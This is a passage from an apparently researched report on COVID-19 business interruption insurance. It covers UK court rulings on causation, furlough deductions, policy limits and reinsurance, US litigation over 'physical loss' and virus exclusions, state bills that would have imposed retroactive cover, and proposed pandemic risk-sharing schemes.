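The prevention-of-access and hybrid clauses set more conditions. Under Hiscox's clause, a disease had to lead to restrictions that left the business unable to use its premises, and that inability had to interrupt its activities.

Hiscox used a nail salon to explain how it would measure the loss. It would assume that nail salons could open but that the pandemic and every other restriction remained, including the order to stay at home. Few customers would have come, so the closure would have cost the salon little. The judges thought that, on its own logic, Hiscox should have assumed that only this one salon could open. With every competitor shut, it might have earned more than usual. The judges could not imagine an insurer wanting to sell cover measured that way, or a business wanting to buy it.

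They held instead that an insurer must pay for income lost through the closure even if other effects of the same pandemic would have kept customers away. The closure still had to be an effective cause of the loss. If travel bans alone had destroyed a travel agency's trade, for example, the agency could not claim merely because customers were also unable to visit its office.

The FCA also won some wider readings of these clauses. The High Court had required a restriction with the force of law, but the UK Supreme Court held that a clear and mandatory instruction could be enough. This helped businesses that closed when the Prime Minister told them to, before the regulations took effect. A business could also claim if it had lost the use of only part of its premises or could not carry on one distinct activity there. A clothes shop that had to close but kept selling online could recover its lost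 shop sales under Arch's clause, but not lost online sales.

### Last year's takings

The trends clauses gave the insurers another way to argue that the loss would have happened anyway. Insurers usually calculate a business interruption claim by comparing takings during the interruption with those of the year before. A trends clause adjusts the earlier figure for changes that would have affected the business anyway, such as steady growth or a strike. Most of the clauses expressly called for an estimate of what would have happened "but for" the damage, and the parties agreed to read "damage" as the insured event. On the insurers' reading, they should have compared the restaurant's takings with no customers to its takings with the few customers it would have had in a pandemic.

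The UK Supreme Court held that these clauses are a means of calculating a loss and should not take away cover that other clauses provide. Unless the wording clearly requires otherwise, the adjustment should leave out anything that arises from the same underlying cause as the insured event. The right comparison was therefore with a year without a pandemic.

This helped businesses whose trade had fallen before they closed. The judges considered a pub that took only 70 per cent of its usual income in the week before the closure, because customers were already frightened of the virus. The High Court would have assumed that this decline continued and calculated the claim from the lower figure, but the Supreme Court ruled that the claim should be based on the pub's usual income.

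The same reading can also help insurers. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, a casino in Mississippi reopened to unusually large crowds because many of its competitors were still closed. It claimed for the custom it said it would have had from the start if it had not been damaged. An American appeal court rejected this argument because assuming the casino was undamaged also meant assuming the hurricane had not happened.

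An English precedent nevertheless favoured the insurers. Hurricanes Katrina and Rita had damaged a New Orleans hotel owned by Orient-Express Hotels, along with much of the surrounding city. Arbitrators in London decided that the company could not recover income it would have lost even if the hotel had been undamaged, because few people would have visited the damaged city anyway. The High Court upheld their decision in 2010. George Leggatt was one of the three arbitrators, and Nicholas Hamblen was the High Court judge. By the time of the COVID-19 case, both were Supreme Court justices. They wrote that their earlier decisions had been wrong, and the Supreme Court overruled the 2010 judgment.

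### Disease "at the premises"

Some policies covered disease only at the premises, not in the surrounding area. Insurers argued that the 2021 ruling did not apply to these clauses. London's ExCeL exhibition centre brought the lead case, claiming around £16 million, according to Insurance Journal.

The insurers had a better argument on clauses covering disease at the premises than on those covering disease within 25 miles. A radius suggests that the parties had a spreading disease in mind, while a clause limited to the premises suggests a local problem, such as food poisoning from a restaurant's kitchen. *Business interruption disease at the premises and causation UK*, from the law firm Deneys, reports the insurers' position that nobody had contemplated anything except isolated events at the premises.

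The Court of Appeal (2024) nevertheless applied the Supreme Court's approach to causation and decided for the policyholders. The Supreme Court refused Allianz permission to appeal (Stewarts, *Supreme Court refuses insurers permission to appeal in ATP test case*), which ended the dispute on 20 December 2024 (Irwin Mitchell, *Business Interruption Insurance*, 2024). A business with such a clause still has to show that someone with COVID-19 was on its premises before the relevant restrictions. That is much harder than finding one case within 25 miles, particularly for a small shop in March 2020, when few people could get a test.

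### Furlough payments

Under the furlough scheme, the government paid most of the wages of employees whom businesses kept on but had no work for. Insurers deducted these payments from claims, relying on clauses that reduce a payout by any costs the business saves because of the insured event. The deductions came to about £1 billion, according to 7KBW's *Supreme Court judgment in furlough appeal* (2026).

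A group of hotels and racecourses took the question to the Supreme Court. Their policies covered government action following a case of COVID-19 within a mile of the premises. They argued that they would have received furlough money whether or not anyone nearby had been ill, so the insured event had not caused the saving. Insurers had earlier used the same "but for" reasoning against policyholders.

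The UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected the policyholders' argument in *Gatwick Investment Ltd and others v Liberty Mutual Insurance Europe SE* (2026). The policyholders could claim for their losses only because the court had refused to apply the "but for" test in 2021, so they could not rely on that test to keep the savings. The court also noted that without furlough they would have dismissed some staff, which would have reduced their wage bills and their claims. If the restaurant in the earlier example received £30,000 in furlough payments and its policy had such a clause, its insurer would pay £78,000 instead of £108,000.

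The ruling is consistent with the 2021 decision and hard to fault as a reading of the contracts. It meant that public money spent on wages also reduced what insurers had to pay.

### One limit or many

Once an insurer had to pay, its policy limits often mattered more than the size of the loss. Suppose a company owns 20 restaurants that each lose £200,000, and its policy has a limit of £250,000. If the limit applies to the company as a whole, the company recovers £250,000 of its £4 million loss. If each restaurant has a separate limit, the company recovers the full £4 million. Larry Silverstein and his insurers disagreed over the same problem, known as aggregation, after September 11.

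AXA argued for a single limit in its case against the restaurant group Corbin & King and lost in 2022. The judge applied a £250,000 limit separately to each of the group's premises and to each round of closures. Insurance Times reported an award of £4.4 million.

Wording that combined all losses from a "single occurrence" produced a different result. In *Various Eateries v Allianz* (2024), the Court of Appeal upheld a ruling that the government's decisions to impose restrictions were the relevant occurrences. A national closure order therefore counted as one occurrence, however many restaurants it shut, but later orders could count as further occurrences. The policyholder had argued for a separate limit for each restaurant, and the insurer had argued that all the losses came from a single source. The wording could therefore change a company's recovery by millions of pounds.

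### The reinsurers' share

Insurers claiming on their own reinsurance had reason to want many losses to count as one. Suppose an insurer pays £50,000 to each of 500 nurseries, £25 million in total, and its excess-of-loss reinsurance covers losses above £10 million per catastrophe. The reinsurer owes £15 million if the closures count as one catastrophe, but nothing if each nursery is a separate loss.

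The insurers Covéa and Markel together paid more than £100 million in COVID-19 claims, according to Fenchurch Law's *Covid "Catastrophe" Triggers BI Reinsurance*. Many of Covéa's customers were nurseries. Both insurers had property catastrophe reinsurance, which insurers mostly buy for storms and floods. Their reinsurers refused to pay, and the disputes went to arbitration and then to the High Court. Simmons & Simmons' *Covid Business Interruption Disputes* explains that the judge agreed with the arbitrators that the losses arose from one catastrophe.

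The Court of Appeal upheld the decision in Covéa's case on 30 September 2024, as 7KBW reported in *UnipolSai Assicurazioni SpA v Covéa Insurance Plc* (2024). The ruling is consistent with the Supreme Court's view that each person's illness was a separate occurrence, because the contracts used different words. According to the legal database Casemine, the court distinguished an "event" from the broader idea of a "catastrophe".

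The reinsurers also relied on an "hours clause", which limits how long a single catastrophe can last. Covéa's reinsurer argued that it owed only for the first 168 hours, or one week. The nurseries were closed from 20 March 2020 until July, according to 4 Pump Court's *Property catastrophe excess of loss reinsurance* (2024), so that limit would have excluded most of the loss. The courts rejected this argument and held that if a nursery's closure began within the period, the reinsurance also covered the income the nursery lost after the period ended.

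HFW points out in *Reinsurance, catastrophes and hours clauses* that this was the first time English courts had considered what "catastrophe" means in such a contract, and that later cases will depend on the wording of their own contracts. The result moved part of Covéa's unexpected loss to a reinsurer that had probably not expected it either.

### What insurers paid

The last figures that the regulator collected, in the FCA's *Business interruption insurance test case* (2023), show the position on 6 March 2023.

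| | Claims | Paid (£m) |
|---|---|---|
| Settled and paid in full | 36,904 | 1,406.7 |
| Part-paid, not yet settled | 1,074 | 294.9 |
| Accepted, nothing yet paid | 5,049 | 0 |
| All accepted claims | 43,027 | 1,701.6 |

Insurers had yet to decide another 341 claims. Settled claims averaged about £38,000 and part-payments on open claims about £275,000, so the open claims tended to be much larger. The data exclude contracts legally classed as "large risks" and policies with five or fewer claims, so the true cost to insurers was higher, and the later rulings raised it further.

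The number of accepted claims was less than an eighth of the estimated 370,000 policyholders whom the case might have affected, partly because the estimate included businesses whose policies turned out not to cover them and others that may never have closed. In 2022 the FCA said the £1.5 billion insurers had paid by then was a direct result of the test case. Insurers would presumably have paid some of that anyway, but they had been refusing thousands of claims before the ruling.

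### Cover sold, or cover nobody priced

One view is that the courts made insurers honour what they had sold, and the policy wordings support this. They covered any notifiable disease, a category that already included plague and SARS, and did not exclude epidemics. None of the seven judges who heard the test case accepted the insurers' main argument. The High Court did find no cover in nine of the 21 policy types, so the courts did not simply favour customers. American courts mostly rejected similar claims, usually because the policies required physical loss or damage.

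Insurers' own conduct is further evidence for this view. Floods in 2009 left the main street of Cockermouth, in north-west England, more or less a building site for six months. A shop there would have lost most of its customers even if it had stayed dry. Insurers still paid claims as though the flood had damaged only the claimant's shop. The Supreme Court took much the same approach to COVID-19.

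The other view is that the courts found cover that insurers had never charged for. The judges did not investigate whether this was so, because under English law a contract means what a reasonable person would have understood it to mean, and evidence of what the insurer privately intended is irrelevant. But the terms of the policies suggest that underwriters had smaller events in mind. The disease clause appeared alongside cover for vermin and drains, cover lasted three months, and one of MS Amlin's policies paid at most £100,000 for any one loss. The 2010 *Orient-Express* decision also gave insurers a respectable reason to believe that they would owe little in a disaster affecting a wide area. They could not rely on it completely, because the judge had given permission for a further appeal and the parties settled before it was heard.

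A rough calculation shows how far the price could have been from the risk. Suppose an insurer expected a pandemic once in 100 years, with every policyholder claiming the average £38,000. The expected cost would be £380 a year per policy. If the insurer also held enough capital to pay every claim, the 8 per cent return used in the earlier example of 10,000 policies would add about £3,000 a year per policy. An insurer with plenty of unrelated business would need less capital, though a pandemic causes losses in many kinds of insurance and in most countries at once.

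The two views are compatible, and both are probably right about the disease clauses. A court can correctly enforce a promise that the insurer never priced. If an insurer had read its wording as the Supreme Court did, it would have had to exclude pandemics or charge for them, and few cafés would have paid more than £3,000 a year for an extension covering disease, rats and blocked drains.

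## COVID-19 business interruption claims in US courts

Few American businesses had a disease clause like those in the British test case. In a letter to Congress, the association of state insurance regulators said that some insurers had offered limited pandemic cover separately, but few businesses had bought it (NAIC 2020). When states ordered restaurants, shops and dental practices to close in March 2020, their owners had to claim under ordinary property insurance, which pays for lost income only after physical loss or damage. Most claims failed because they did not meet that condition, so US courts rarely had to decide, as the British judges did, whether a few local illnesses could cause a national lockdown.

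*North State Deli, LLC v. The Cincinnati Insurance Co* (North Carolina Court of Appeals, 2022) quotes one such clause, from policies Cincinnati sold to a group of restaurants. Cincinnati promised to replace income lost while the restaurants suspended operations during a "period of restoration". This period normally ends when the owner should have repaired or replaced the property, or has moved elsewhere. The suspension had to result from direct "loss" to property, and the policy defined "loss" as accidental physical loss or accidental physical damage. Other insurers' forms usually required "direct physical loss of or damage to" property.

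Even when a restaurant's all-risks policy did not mention viruses, the loss had to be physical to be covered.

### Is an empty dining room a physical loss?

Tom Baker, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, runs the Covid Coverage Litigation Tracker, a database of these lawsuits. *U.S. Covid 19 Insurance Litigation and the Future of Business Income Protection* (Baker 2021) distinguished three readings that judges had adopted.

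On the broadest reading of "physical loss", a closure order is enough, because a restaurateur who may not seat anyone in the dining room has lost it for the time being, even if nothing is damaged. Policyholders pointed out that the forms cover "loss of" property as well as "damage to" it, so "loss of" should cover something that "damage to" does not. Insurers could answer that it does, because a stolen oven is physically lost but not damaged. They could also argue that if losing the use of a room counts as physical loss, so does losing a liquor licence.

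A narrower reading requires the virus to be present in the building. If it is on the surfaces and in the air, the building is unsafe, and the owner has to restrict its use. A Louisiana Supreme Court justice, dissenting in a COVID-19 case, compared this to smoke from a fire next door that closes a business until someone gets rid of the smell. Farella Braun + Martel's *Judges Wipe Out Business Interruption Policyholders' First (And Only) COVID Win* quotes the comparison with approval.

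The narrowest reading requires a structural change to the property. A virus that can be wiped off surfaces does not meet that requirement, so most COVID-19 claims fail at once. This was also the most common reading. In *Reinfection*, Shugrue, Stempel and colleagues (2021) found that about 60 per cent of the tracker's rulings required a permanent structural alteration or something close to it. Insurers won essentially all of those cases. Only about a third of the rulings discussed the difference between "loss" and "damage", and doing so made no apparent difference to who won.

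Stempel and Knutsen (2020) argued that courts had interpreted the same policy language more generously before the pandemic. United Policyholders (2021), a group that supports insurance customers, cited cases in which judges had found physical loss from dangerous conditions that later cleared by themselves. Those cases are a fair answer to the claim that a virus is too short-lived to count as physical loss, but they help less when a business relied only on a closure order and never alleged that the virus was on its premises.

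### A pandemic exclusion, fourteen years early

Insurers had considered pandemic losses under these policies before COVID-19. The SARS outbreak of 2003 kept guests away from hotels in Asia, and United Policyholders contends that insurers paid some of the hotels' losses. In July 2006 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which had drafted the terrorism exclusion after September 11, announced an exclusion for viruses and bacteria. In its circular, *New Endorsements Filed to Address Exclusion of Loss Due to Virus* (Podoshen 2006), ISO explained that the existing pollution exclusion addressed contamination only in general terms, and that it thought viruses and bacteria needed specific wording. The circular's examples included SARS, avian flu and anthrax, according to the insurance law newsletter Coverage Opinions.

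The exclusion removes coverage for loss caused by any virus, bacterium or other microorganism that can make people ill. The American Association of Insurance Services, which also drafts standard policy forms, filed its own version that November with an avian flu pandemic in mind, Claims Journal reported.

Insurers had covered terrorism without charging for it until the 9/11 attacks cost them tens of billions of dollars. A much smaller loss from disease led the industry to write a virus exclusion fourteen years before COVID-19. But insurers did not have to use this ISO form, and many left it out. Cincinnati and Erie, for example, regularly sold policies without a virus exclusion.

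### What the regulators heard

The two forms bodies sought state regulators' approval on behalf of hundreds of insurers, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Here we go again* (2020). ISO told regulators that property policies "have not been a source of recovery" for contamination by disease-causing agents, but that the prospect of a pandemic raised the concern that policyholders would try to claim for such losses.

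If property policies had covered viruses before the exclusion, insurers were removing coverage, and a regulator might have asked for lower premiums in return. Otherwise, the exclusion merely confirmed what customers were already paying for. United Policyholders argued that the SARS payments showed the policies had covered viruses, and that some insurers had misled regulators. Some policyholders asked courts to disregard the exclusion for that reason, under a theory called regulatory estoppel.

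Law360's *Regulatory Estoppel Does Not Invalidate the Virus Exclusion* notes that policyholders have seldom invoked regulatory estoppel. Deceit is hard to prove because ISO told regulators in its circular that viruses could "arguably" contaminate property and that whether this was property damage might be disputed.

That candour was less helpful to insurers whose policies lacked the virus exclusion. In a brief to California's supreme court, California Pizza Kitchen (2023) and other businesses asked what purpose the exclusion served if a virus could never cause physical loss. The usual answer is that drafters add exclusions to avoid disputes as well as to remove cover. This is reasonable, but it implies that whether a virus could cause physical loss was open to dispute.

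### The tracker's figures

A litigation tracker recorded just under 2,500 suits by businesses, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Insurers (mostly) successful on COVID-19 business interruption lawsuits*. The true number is higher because state courts have no common electronic index. Bender and Baker (2021) estimated in January 2021 that the tracker was missing as many as 553 state cases. By early February, policyholders had voluntarily dropped 197 suits, more than judges had dismissed.

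By 7 July 2021, judges had issued 484 rulings on the merits, and insurers had won 417 of them (86 per cent). Judges dismissed the whole case in 391 rulings (81 per cent of the total), usually without letting the policyholder try again. In 49 of the policyholders' 67 wins, the judge had only refused to dismiss the case, so the policyholder still had to prove it. Judges granted a policyholder's request for judgment without a trial in only nine rulings.

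Baker's figures from March 2021 separate policies with a virus exclusion from those without one. The table counts a court's refusal to dismiss a case as a win for the policyholder.

| Insurers' wins by March 2021 | State courts | Federal courts |
|---|---|---|
| Policy had a virus exclusion | 19 of 32 (59%) | 129 of 135 (96%) |
| Policy had no virus exclusion | 10 of 28 (36%) | 58 of 68 (85%) |

The exclusion helped insurers, but the choice of court mattered more. Insurers without the exclusion did better in federal court than insurers with it did in state court. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, and the state sample is small. Still, insurers acted as though they preferred federal judges. An out-of-state defendant can usually move a case worth more than $75,000 from state to federal court, and insurers had done this in about a third of the 1,099 federal cases in the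 tracker as of January 2021. Federal judges then had to apply state insurance law before any state's highest court had ruled on these claims.

The judges' political backgrounds may also have had some influence. In a preliminary analysis by Shugrue and colleagues, insurers won 95 per cent of rulings by Republican-appointed federal judges and 87.5 per cent of those by Democratic appointees.

As rulings accumulated, insurers began to win most cases even when the policy lacked an exclusion. Baker (2021) counted eight wins for policyholders and four for insurers in such cases by mid-October 2020. Five months later, insurers had won 68 and policyholders 28. The law firm SDV (2022) reviewed more than 600 decisions on policies of all kinds and found that insurers had won over 90 per cent of cases by January 2022.

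The exclusion also indirectly made it harder to argue physical loss. A restaurant had a better argument if it alleged that the virus was on its tables, but the exclusion removed coverage for losses caused by a virus. It could try to avoid the exclusion by blaming only the closure order, but then it had to persuade a judge that an order can cause physical loss. Policyholders who argued that the order and not the virus had caused their losses succeeded in fewer than 5 per cent of the rulings where this could be determined.

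### A dentist in Pennsylvania

Federal appeal courts mostly agreed with the trial judges. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, two rulings under Massachusetts law held that a policy does not cover viruses just because it lacks a virus exclusion. In a case brought by Santo's Italian Cafe, the Sixth Circuit wrote that stretching a policy beyond its terms creates "an insurance product that covers something no one paid for" and may leave too little money for the perils that customers did pay to insure.

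Pennsylvania's supreme court gave one of the clearest statements of the insurers' case in *Ungarean v. CNA* (2024). State orders had restricted a dental practice, and the court reversed a lower appeal court's ruling that the practice's policy covered the lost income. National Law Review's *COVID-19 Business Interruption Cases Reach the End of the Road* (2025) explains that the judges read the words "direct physical loss of or damage to property" together with the policy's period of restoration, which was the time needed to repair, rebuild or replace the property, or to move to another site. The judges concluded that coverage required a physical change to the property that made one of these steps necessary. Nothing at the dental practice needed repair, so its losses were purely economic.

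The restoration clause is a strong argument against counting a closure order as physical loss. If such an order counted, the policy would offer no sensible way to work out when payments should stop, because there would be no repairs to complete.

### The restaurants that won

On 13 December 2024, the Supreme Court of North Carolina ruled for restaurants claiming COVID-19 business interruption losses in *N. State Deli, LLC v. Cincinnati Ins. Co.* (2024). Only Vermont's supreme court had previously sided with policyholders, according to McGuireWoods' *North Carolina Supreme Court Unlocks the Door to COVID-19 Business Interruption Coverage* (2024).

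The court held that a reasonable restaurant owner could expect "direct physical loss" to include orders that took away the use of the dining room. According to the reasoning quoted in Carrier Management (2024), the policy had no virus exclusion, and the judges resolved the ambiguity in favour of cover. The restaurants were covered even though they could still cook for takeaway and delivery, because they had lost a material part of what the property was for.

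Cincinnati could not rely on the period of restoration as CNA had, because the court read Cincinnati's policy as paying for up to 12 months even if nothing needed repair. This difference in wording explains part of the disagreement with Pennsylvania. The rest comes from the rule on ambiguity, under which the restaurants needed only a reasonable reading of the policy, not the best one. The insurers' reading fits the standard forms better, but ISO had told regulators that property damage from a virus was open to dispute, which makes it hard to call the restaurants' reading unreasonable.

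The victory came too late to help many other policyholders, because property policies in North Carolina generally give customers two or three years to sue, and those periods had run out. On the same day, in *Cato Corporation v. Zurich*, the court enforced a contamination exclusion against another policyholder. National Law Review described the Pennsylvania and North Carolina decisions as "presumably" the last from state supreme courts on these claims.

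### Bills to rewrite the policies

Some state legislators had tried to settle the question of coverage before the courts could. On 16 March 2020, according to the law firm Duane Morris, a New Jersey Assembly committee approved A-3844, a bill that would have treated business interruption policies already in force as covering "global virus transmission or pandemic". It would have applied to businesses with fewer than 100 employees and let insurers seek reimbursement from a state fund financed by charges on insurers. Bloomberg Law's *Covid-19 State Legislation Could Shake Up Insurance Contracts* listed nearly identical proposals in at least five other states: Ohio, New York, Massachusetts, Pennsylvania and Louisiana.

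Courts in both countries were interpreting existing insurance policies, whereas these bills would have changed the policies' terms after the losses occurred. The US Constitution forbids states to pass laws that impair contracts. A lobbying paper for insurance agents, published by IA Magazine (2024), said this was "not a close legal question".

Insurers would probably have won a constitutional challenge to the 2020 state bills that would have made them pay COVID-19 business interruption claims, but the states had a serious argument, and no court had to decide. According to the law firm Wilson Elser, the US Supreme Court first asks whether a law substantially impairs a contract, then examines the law's purpose and necessity. The bills plainly would have impaired contracts substantially. In 1934, during the Depression, the Court upheld a Minnesota law that gave homeowners more time before lenders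 could foreclose, and a pandemic is a comparable emergency. But the Minnesota law only delayed payment of existing debts, whereas the 2020 bills would have created new ones. Insurers could also have argued that the bills took their property without due process, an objection that Kennedys' *Proposed COVID-19 legislation in New Jersey* sets out.

A more practical objection was that retroactive cover could bankrupt insurers, which also had to pay for storms and car accidents. NAIC opposed it for this reason, citing industry estimates of at least $255 billion in losses a month. Insurers had a reason to give a high figure, and by their own estimate only 30 to 40 per cent of small businesses had any business interruption cover. But even a tenth of the estimated monthly loss would have cost them more over three months than the September 11 attacks did. New Jersey's fund would not have solved this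 problem, because it would have spread the loss among insurers, nearly all of which would have been facing the same claims at the same time.

No state passed such a law. New Jersey's bill stalled after the committee vote, amid protests from insurers and pressure to let them work the problem out privately, according to White and Williams' *New Jersey's Proposed COVID-2019 Business Interruption Insurance Legislation Fails to Socially Distance*. In Law360's *NJ Pandemic Insurance Bill Seems to Be Dead*, a critic of the bill said policymakers recognised that a global event probably needed a national solution. By the end of March, Congress had created the Paycheck Protection Program to help small firms keep paying staff, which made the state bills less urgent.

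Baker thought it would have been better for governments to reinsure business interruption policies retroactively. Insurers already knew how to measure lost income, so they could have directed relief to the businesses that had lost the most. Public money would also have answered the solvency objection, unlike bills that left insurers with the whole cost.

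## Proposals for pandemic risk pools

The state bills of 2020 would have made insurers pay for losses that businesses had already suffered. Insurers, policyholders and legislators also drew up plans for the next pandemic, several of which borrowed from the terrorism schemes. None of the broad plans proposed in the United States, Britain, France or Switzerland became law.

### What businesses could buy before COVID-19

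Businesses could insure against pandemics before 2020, but hardly any did. In 2018 the reinsurer Munich Re, the broker Marsh and the epidemic modeller Metabiota began to offer PathogenRX, which covered business interruptions that involved no property damage. They sold one policy, according to GAO's *Pandemic Risk* (2023). That doesn't show whether the price was too high or buyers thought a pandemic was unlikely.

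Event organisers bought rather more communicable disease cover, which insurers typically offered to add to event cancellation policies for an extra charge. The All England Club, which runs the Wimbledon tennis tournament, reportedly paid about £1.5 million a year for 17 years for a policy that included pandemics, and collected about £114 million after cancelling the 2020 event. The National Collegiate Athletic Association, which organises American college sport, received $270 million for its cancelled championships, including a basketball tournament that should have brought in more than $800 million.

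GAO reports that event cancellation claims had cost insurers and reinsurers $6.5 billion worldwide by February 2022. These losses were correlated too, since the virus cancelled events everywhere at once, but insurers had sold little enough of this coverage that they could pay the claims and survive. They then withdrew most of the coverage or charged much more for lower limits. The college association set up a captive insurer in 2022.

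The World Bank had tried to get investors to take on pandemic risk. In 2017, to help poor countries respond to outbreaks, it sold $320 million of pandemic catastrophe bonds and arranged another $105 million of similar cover through derivatives. One class of bond paid 6.5 percentage points above a benchmark rate, and a riskier class paid 11.1 points above.

The World Bank's pandemic bonds paid out according to a formula rather than countries' actual costs. For a coronavirus, at least 12 weeks had to pass from the start of the outbreak, deaths had to reach set levels in more than one country, and cases still had to be rising. The formula prevented arguments about the size of the loss but delayed payment. The World Bank announced a payout of about $196 million in April 2020, when COVID-19 had already spread to nearly every country. Holders of the riskier bonds lost all their money, and holders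 of the others lost about a sixth.

Ebola killed more than 2,000 people in the Democratic Republic of Congo from 2018 to 2020, but the World Bank's pandemic bonds paid nothing because they required at least 20 deaths in a second country. The bank let the bonds mature in 2020 and did not replace them.

### How far the losses exceed insurers' capital

The most quoted case against private pandemic insurance is the Geneva Association's *An Investigation into the Insurability of Pandemic Risk* (Schanz, Eling and colleagues, 2020). It calculated that insurers would have to collect business interruption premiums for 150 years to cover the global output lost in 2020.

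The 150-year figure is the forecast loss in world output divided by the annual premiums for business interruption insurance. The World Bank forecast that the world economy would shrink by 5.2 per cent in 2020, or about $4.5 trillion. Businesses pay $115 billion a year for commercial property insurance, and an estimated 20 to 25 per cent of that is for business interruption, which gives at most about $30 billion.

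The chief executives of Allianz and AIG co-sponsored the study, which appeared between the two rulings in the British test case. Insurers had an interest in showing that no one could expect them to pay for a pandemic.

The figure of 150 years is weaker evidence than it seems, because business interruption premiums pay for losses from events such as fires and floods, and insurers would charge extra to cover pandemics. The industry experts cited in the study expected a major pandemic every 30 to 40 years. At that rate, a $4.5 trillion loss averages $113 billion to $150 billion a year, which is four or five times what businesses pay for interruption cover but only 7 to 9 per cent of all property and casualty premiums. Schanz and colleagues also acknowledge that lost output is an imperfect measure of businesses' losses.

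Their comparison with capital is much harder to rebut. They put the capital of the world's property and casualty insurers at about $1.6 trillion, all of which already backs policies covering homes, cars, injured workers and other risks. A third of the estimated loss would use up nearly all of it. The world economy shrank by about 3 per cent, less than the World Bank had forecast, but that is still well over $2 trillion.

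American estimates were more extreme. In 2020, state regulators quoted an estimate of $255 billion a month from the American Property Casualty Insurance Association (APCIA), the trade body that had lobbied over terrorism insurance. That was the low end of a range that reached $431 billion, and it covered only businesses with fewer than 100 employees. Most of these businesses had no business interruption cover, but if all of them had been fully insured, their claims would have exhausted American property and casualty insurers' capital in two or three months.

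Schernberg cites an estimate by Robert Hartwig and colleagues of about $1 trillion a month for American businesses of all sizes. The American economy produced roughly $1.8 trillion a month before the pandemic, so the estimate is plausible only for a shutdown in which most businesses earn almost nothing. That was not the case for most of 2020.

A comparison by GAO, which has no stake in insurers' profits, supports the same conclusion. The four largest federal relief programmes for small businesses paid out about $1.2 trillion, while American property and casualty insurers had about $1 trillion of capital at the end of 2022. Relief payments are also an inexact measure of losses, but even if the estimates were wrong by half, private insurers still could not safely cover most of the country's businesses.

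### A loss that governments decide on

Insurers also objected that lockdowns are decisions rather than accidents. An insurer can estimate how often a new virus will appear, but a restaurant's losses depend on whether a governor closes it and for how long. Schanz and colleagues argue that insurers cannot predict or model these decisions.

That is slightly overstated. Insurers already cover terrorism, which is also a deliberate act, and two reinsurers told GAO that they could overcome the modelling problems, but they thought the resulting price would be unaffordable. Uncertainty about lockdowns raises that price, but the cover would be expensive even if everyone agreed on the odds, because losses are correlated.

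Life and health insurers, by contrast, generally cover pandemics. They have long records of deaths to work from, and a life insurer that also sells pensions pays out less in pensions when more people die. Hospitals have limited beds and postpone other treatment, which holds down health claims. The problem is therefore mainly with business income, so nearly all the proposals focused on it.

### The American plans

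The best-known proposal was the *Pandemic Risk Insurance Act of 2020*, which Representative Carolyn Maloney of New York introduced in May 2020. It copied the terrorism programme's formula but with terms far more generous to insurers. An insurer's deductible would have been 5 per cent of its premiums instead of 20 per cent, and the Treasury would have paid 95 per cent of losses above that instead of 80 per cent. An earlier draft would have charged insurers for this reinsurance and capped the programme at $500 billion, according to the law firm Locke Lord (2020). The bill as introduced dropped the charge and raised the cap to $750 billion.

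Insurers disagreed about how much risk to take. According to the insurance technology company bolttech, APCIA and the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies, another trade body, wanted the government to do more than backstop insurers' payments. The trade bodies' plan left all the basic cover to the government. Two large insurers, Chubb and Zurich, offered plans under which insurers like them could bear a small share of the risk. The U.S. Treasury's *Pandemic Response Revenue Replacement Mechanisms* compares these designs in a table that also includes Maloney's second bill, the *Pandemic Risk Insurance Act of 2021*.

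| Plan | What a business receives | Trigger | Who bears the loss | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 bill | Ordinary business interruption or event cancellation claim | Federal health emergency and more than $250m of insured losses | Insurers pay their deductibles and 5% of the rest; the Treasury pays 95%; total capped at $750bn | Insurers set it; nothing for the federal share |
| Trade bodies | Up to 80% of revenue for three months, to spend on payroll and other costs | President declares an emergency at a governor's request, and the closure covers that type of business | Government | One rate for all, set by the Treasury |
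| Chubb, up to 500 employees | Three months' payroll | Federal declaration and a lockdown | Insurers up to $15bn at first; government up to $735bn | Covers insurers' share only |
| Chubb, over 500 employees | Actual expenses for up to three months, at most $50m | Same | Insurers up to $15bn at first; government up to $385bn | Covers both shares |
| Zurich | Up to 80% of expenses for three months | Federal declaration and a state closure order | Each insurer keeps 0, 5 or 10% of a policy; government bears the rest | 2% of the cover each year for small firms, 3% for large ones, with a subsidy |
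| 2021 bill | Part of 180 days' payroll and fixed costs, plus pandemic cover in other policies | Federal health emergency; for the payroll cover, also a local closure order | Insurers 5%; Treasury 95% | Nothing for the federal share for about five years |

The 2020 bill would have let insurers decide each year whether to take part. Participating insurers would have had to offer pandemic cover in every business interruption policy, on much the same terms as for other perils. The 2021 bill would have made this compulsory for all insurers and extended it to other kinds of insurance, including liability. It would also have cancelled existing pandemic exclusions, as Congress did with terrorism exclusions in 2002, and let insurers restore them only if the customer agreed or refused to pay for the cover.

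Chubb designed its small-business plan to be hard to refuse. Insurers would have had to offer it, and businesses that declined would have had to acknowledge giving up the programme's federal benefits. In its *Pandemic Business Interruption Program* (2020), Chubb expected about 90 per cent of small businesses to buy the cover. It expected about 30 per cent of larger companies to do so, which could refuse freely and would have paid for the government's share as well as the insurer's.

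### One closed restaurant

Suppose an American restaurant takes in $100,000 a month. It spends $38,000 on food and other costs that stop when it closes, $35,000 on wages, and $20,000 on rent, loans and other costs that continue. The remaining $7,000 is profit. In a new pandemic, the governor closes restaurants for three months.

Under the 2020 bill, the restaurant makes an ordinary business interruption claim for its lost profit and continuing costs. If it keeps its staff, the claim is $62,000 a month, or $186,000 in total, minus any losses during a waiting period of two or three days. An adjuster has to check the figures, and GAO notes that such claims often take months or even years to settle fully.

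Suppose the restaurant's insurer earned $1 billion in premiums last year and faces $450 million of pandemic claims. It pays a $50 million deductible and 5 per cent of the remaining $400 million, for a total of $70 million. The Treasury pays the other $380 million. In the same proportions, the insurer pays about $29,000 of the restaurant's claim and the Treasury about $157,000.

Under Chubb's plan, the restaurant receives three months' wages, $105,000, soon after a 14-day waiting period. The amount was fixed when the restaurant bought the policy, so nobody has to investigate its loss. Insurers call this parametric cover. The insurer pays 6 per cent, or $6,300, and the government pays $98,700. The restaurant must keep its staff on the payroll, so the whole payment goes on wages. It has to find another $60,000 for rent and other costs, unless it is a type of business for which Chubb would have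 added operating costs to the payment.

If the governor lifts the order after one month, the restaurant has lost $62,000. The 2020 bill would have paid for that loss, while Chubb's plan would still have paid $105,000. Parametric cover is both quick and inaccurate because it pays without measuring the actual loss, as with the World Bank's bonds. With millions of businesses claiming at once, speed is probably worth some inaccuracy, and many of the insurers and experts GAO consulted agreed. Chubb's *Business Expense Insurance Program* (2020) also argues for speed, using the example of a clothing chain with 125 employees to show that a business needs the money early enough to avoid laying people off.

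### Who would have paid the premium

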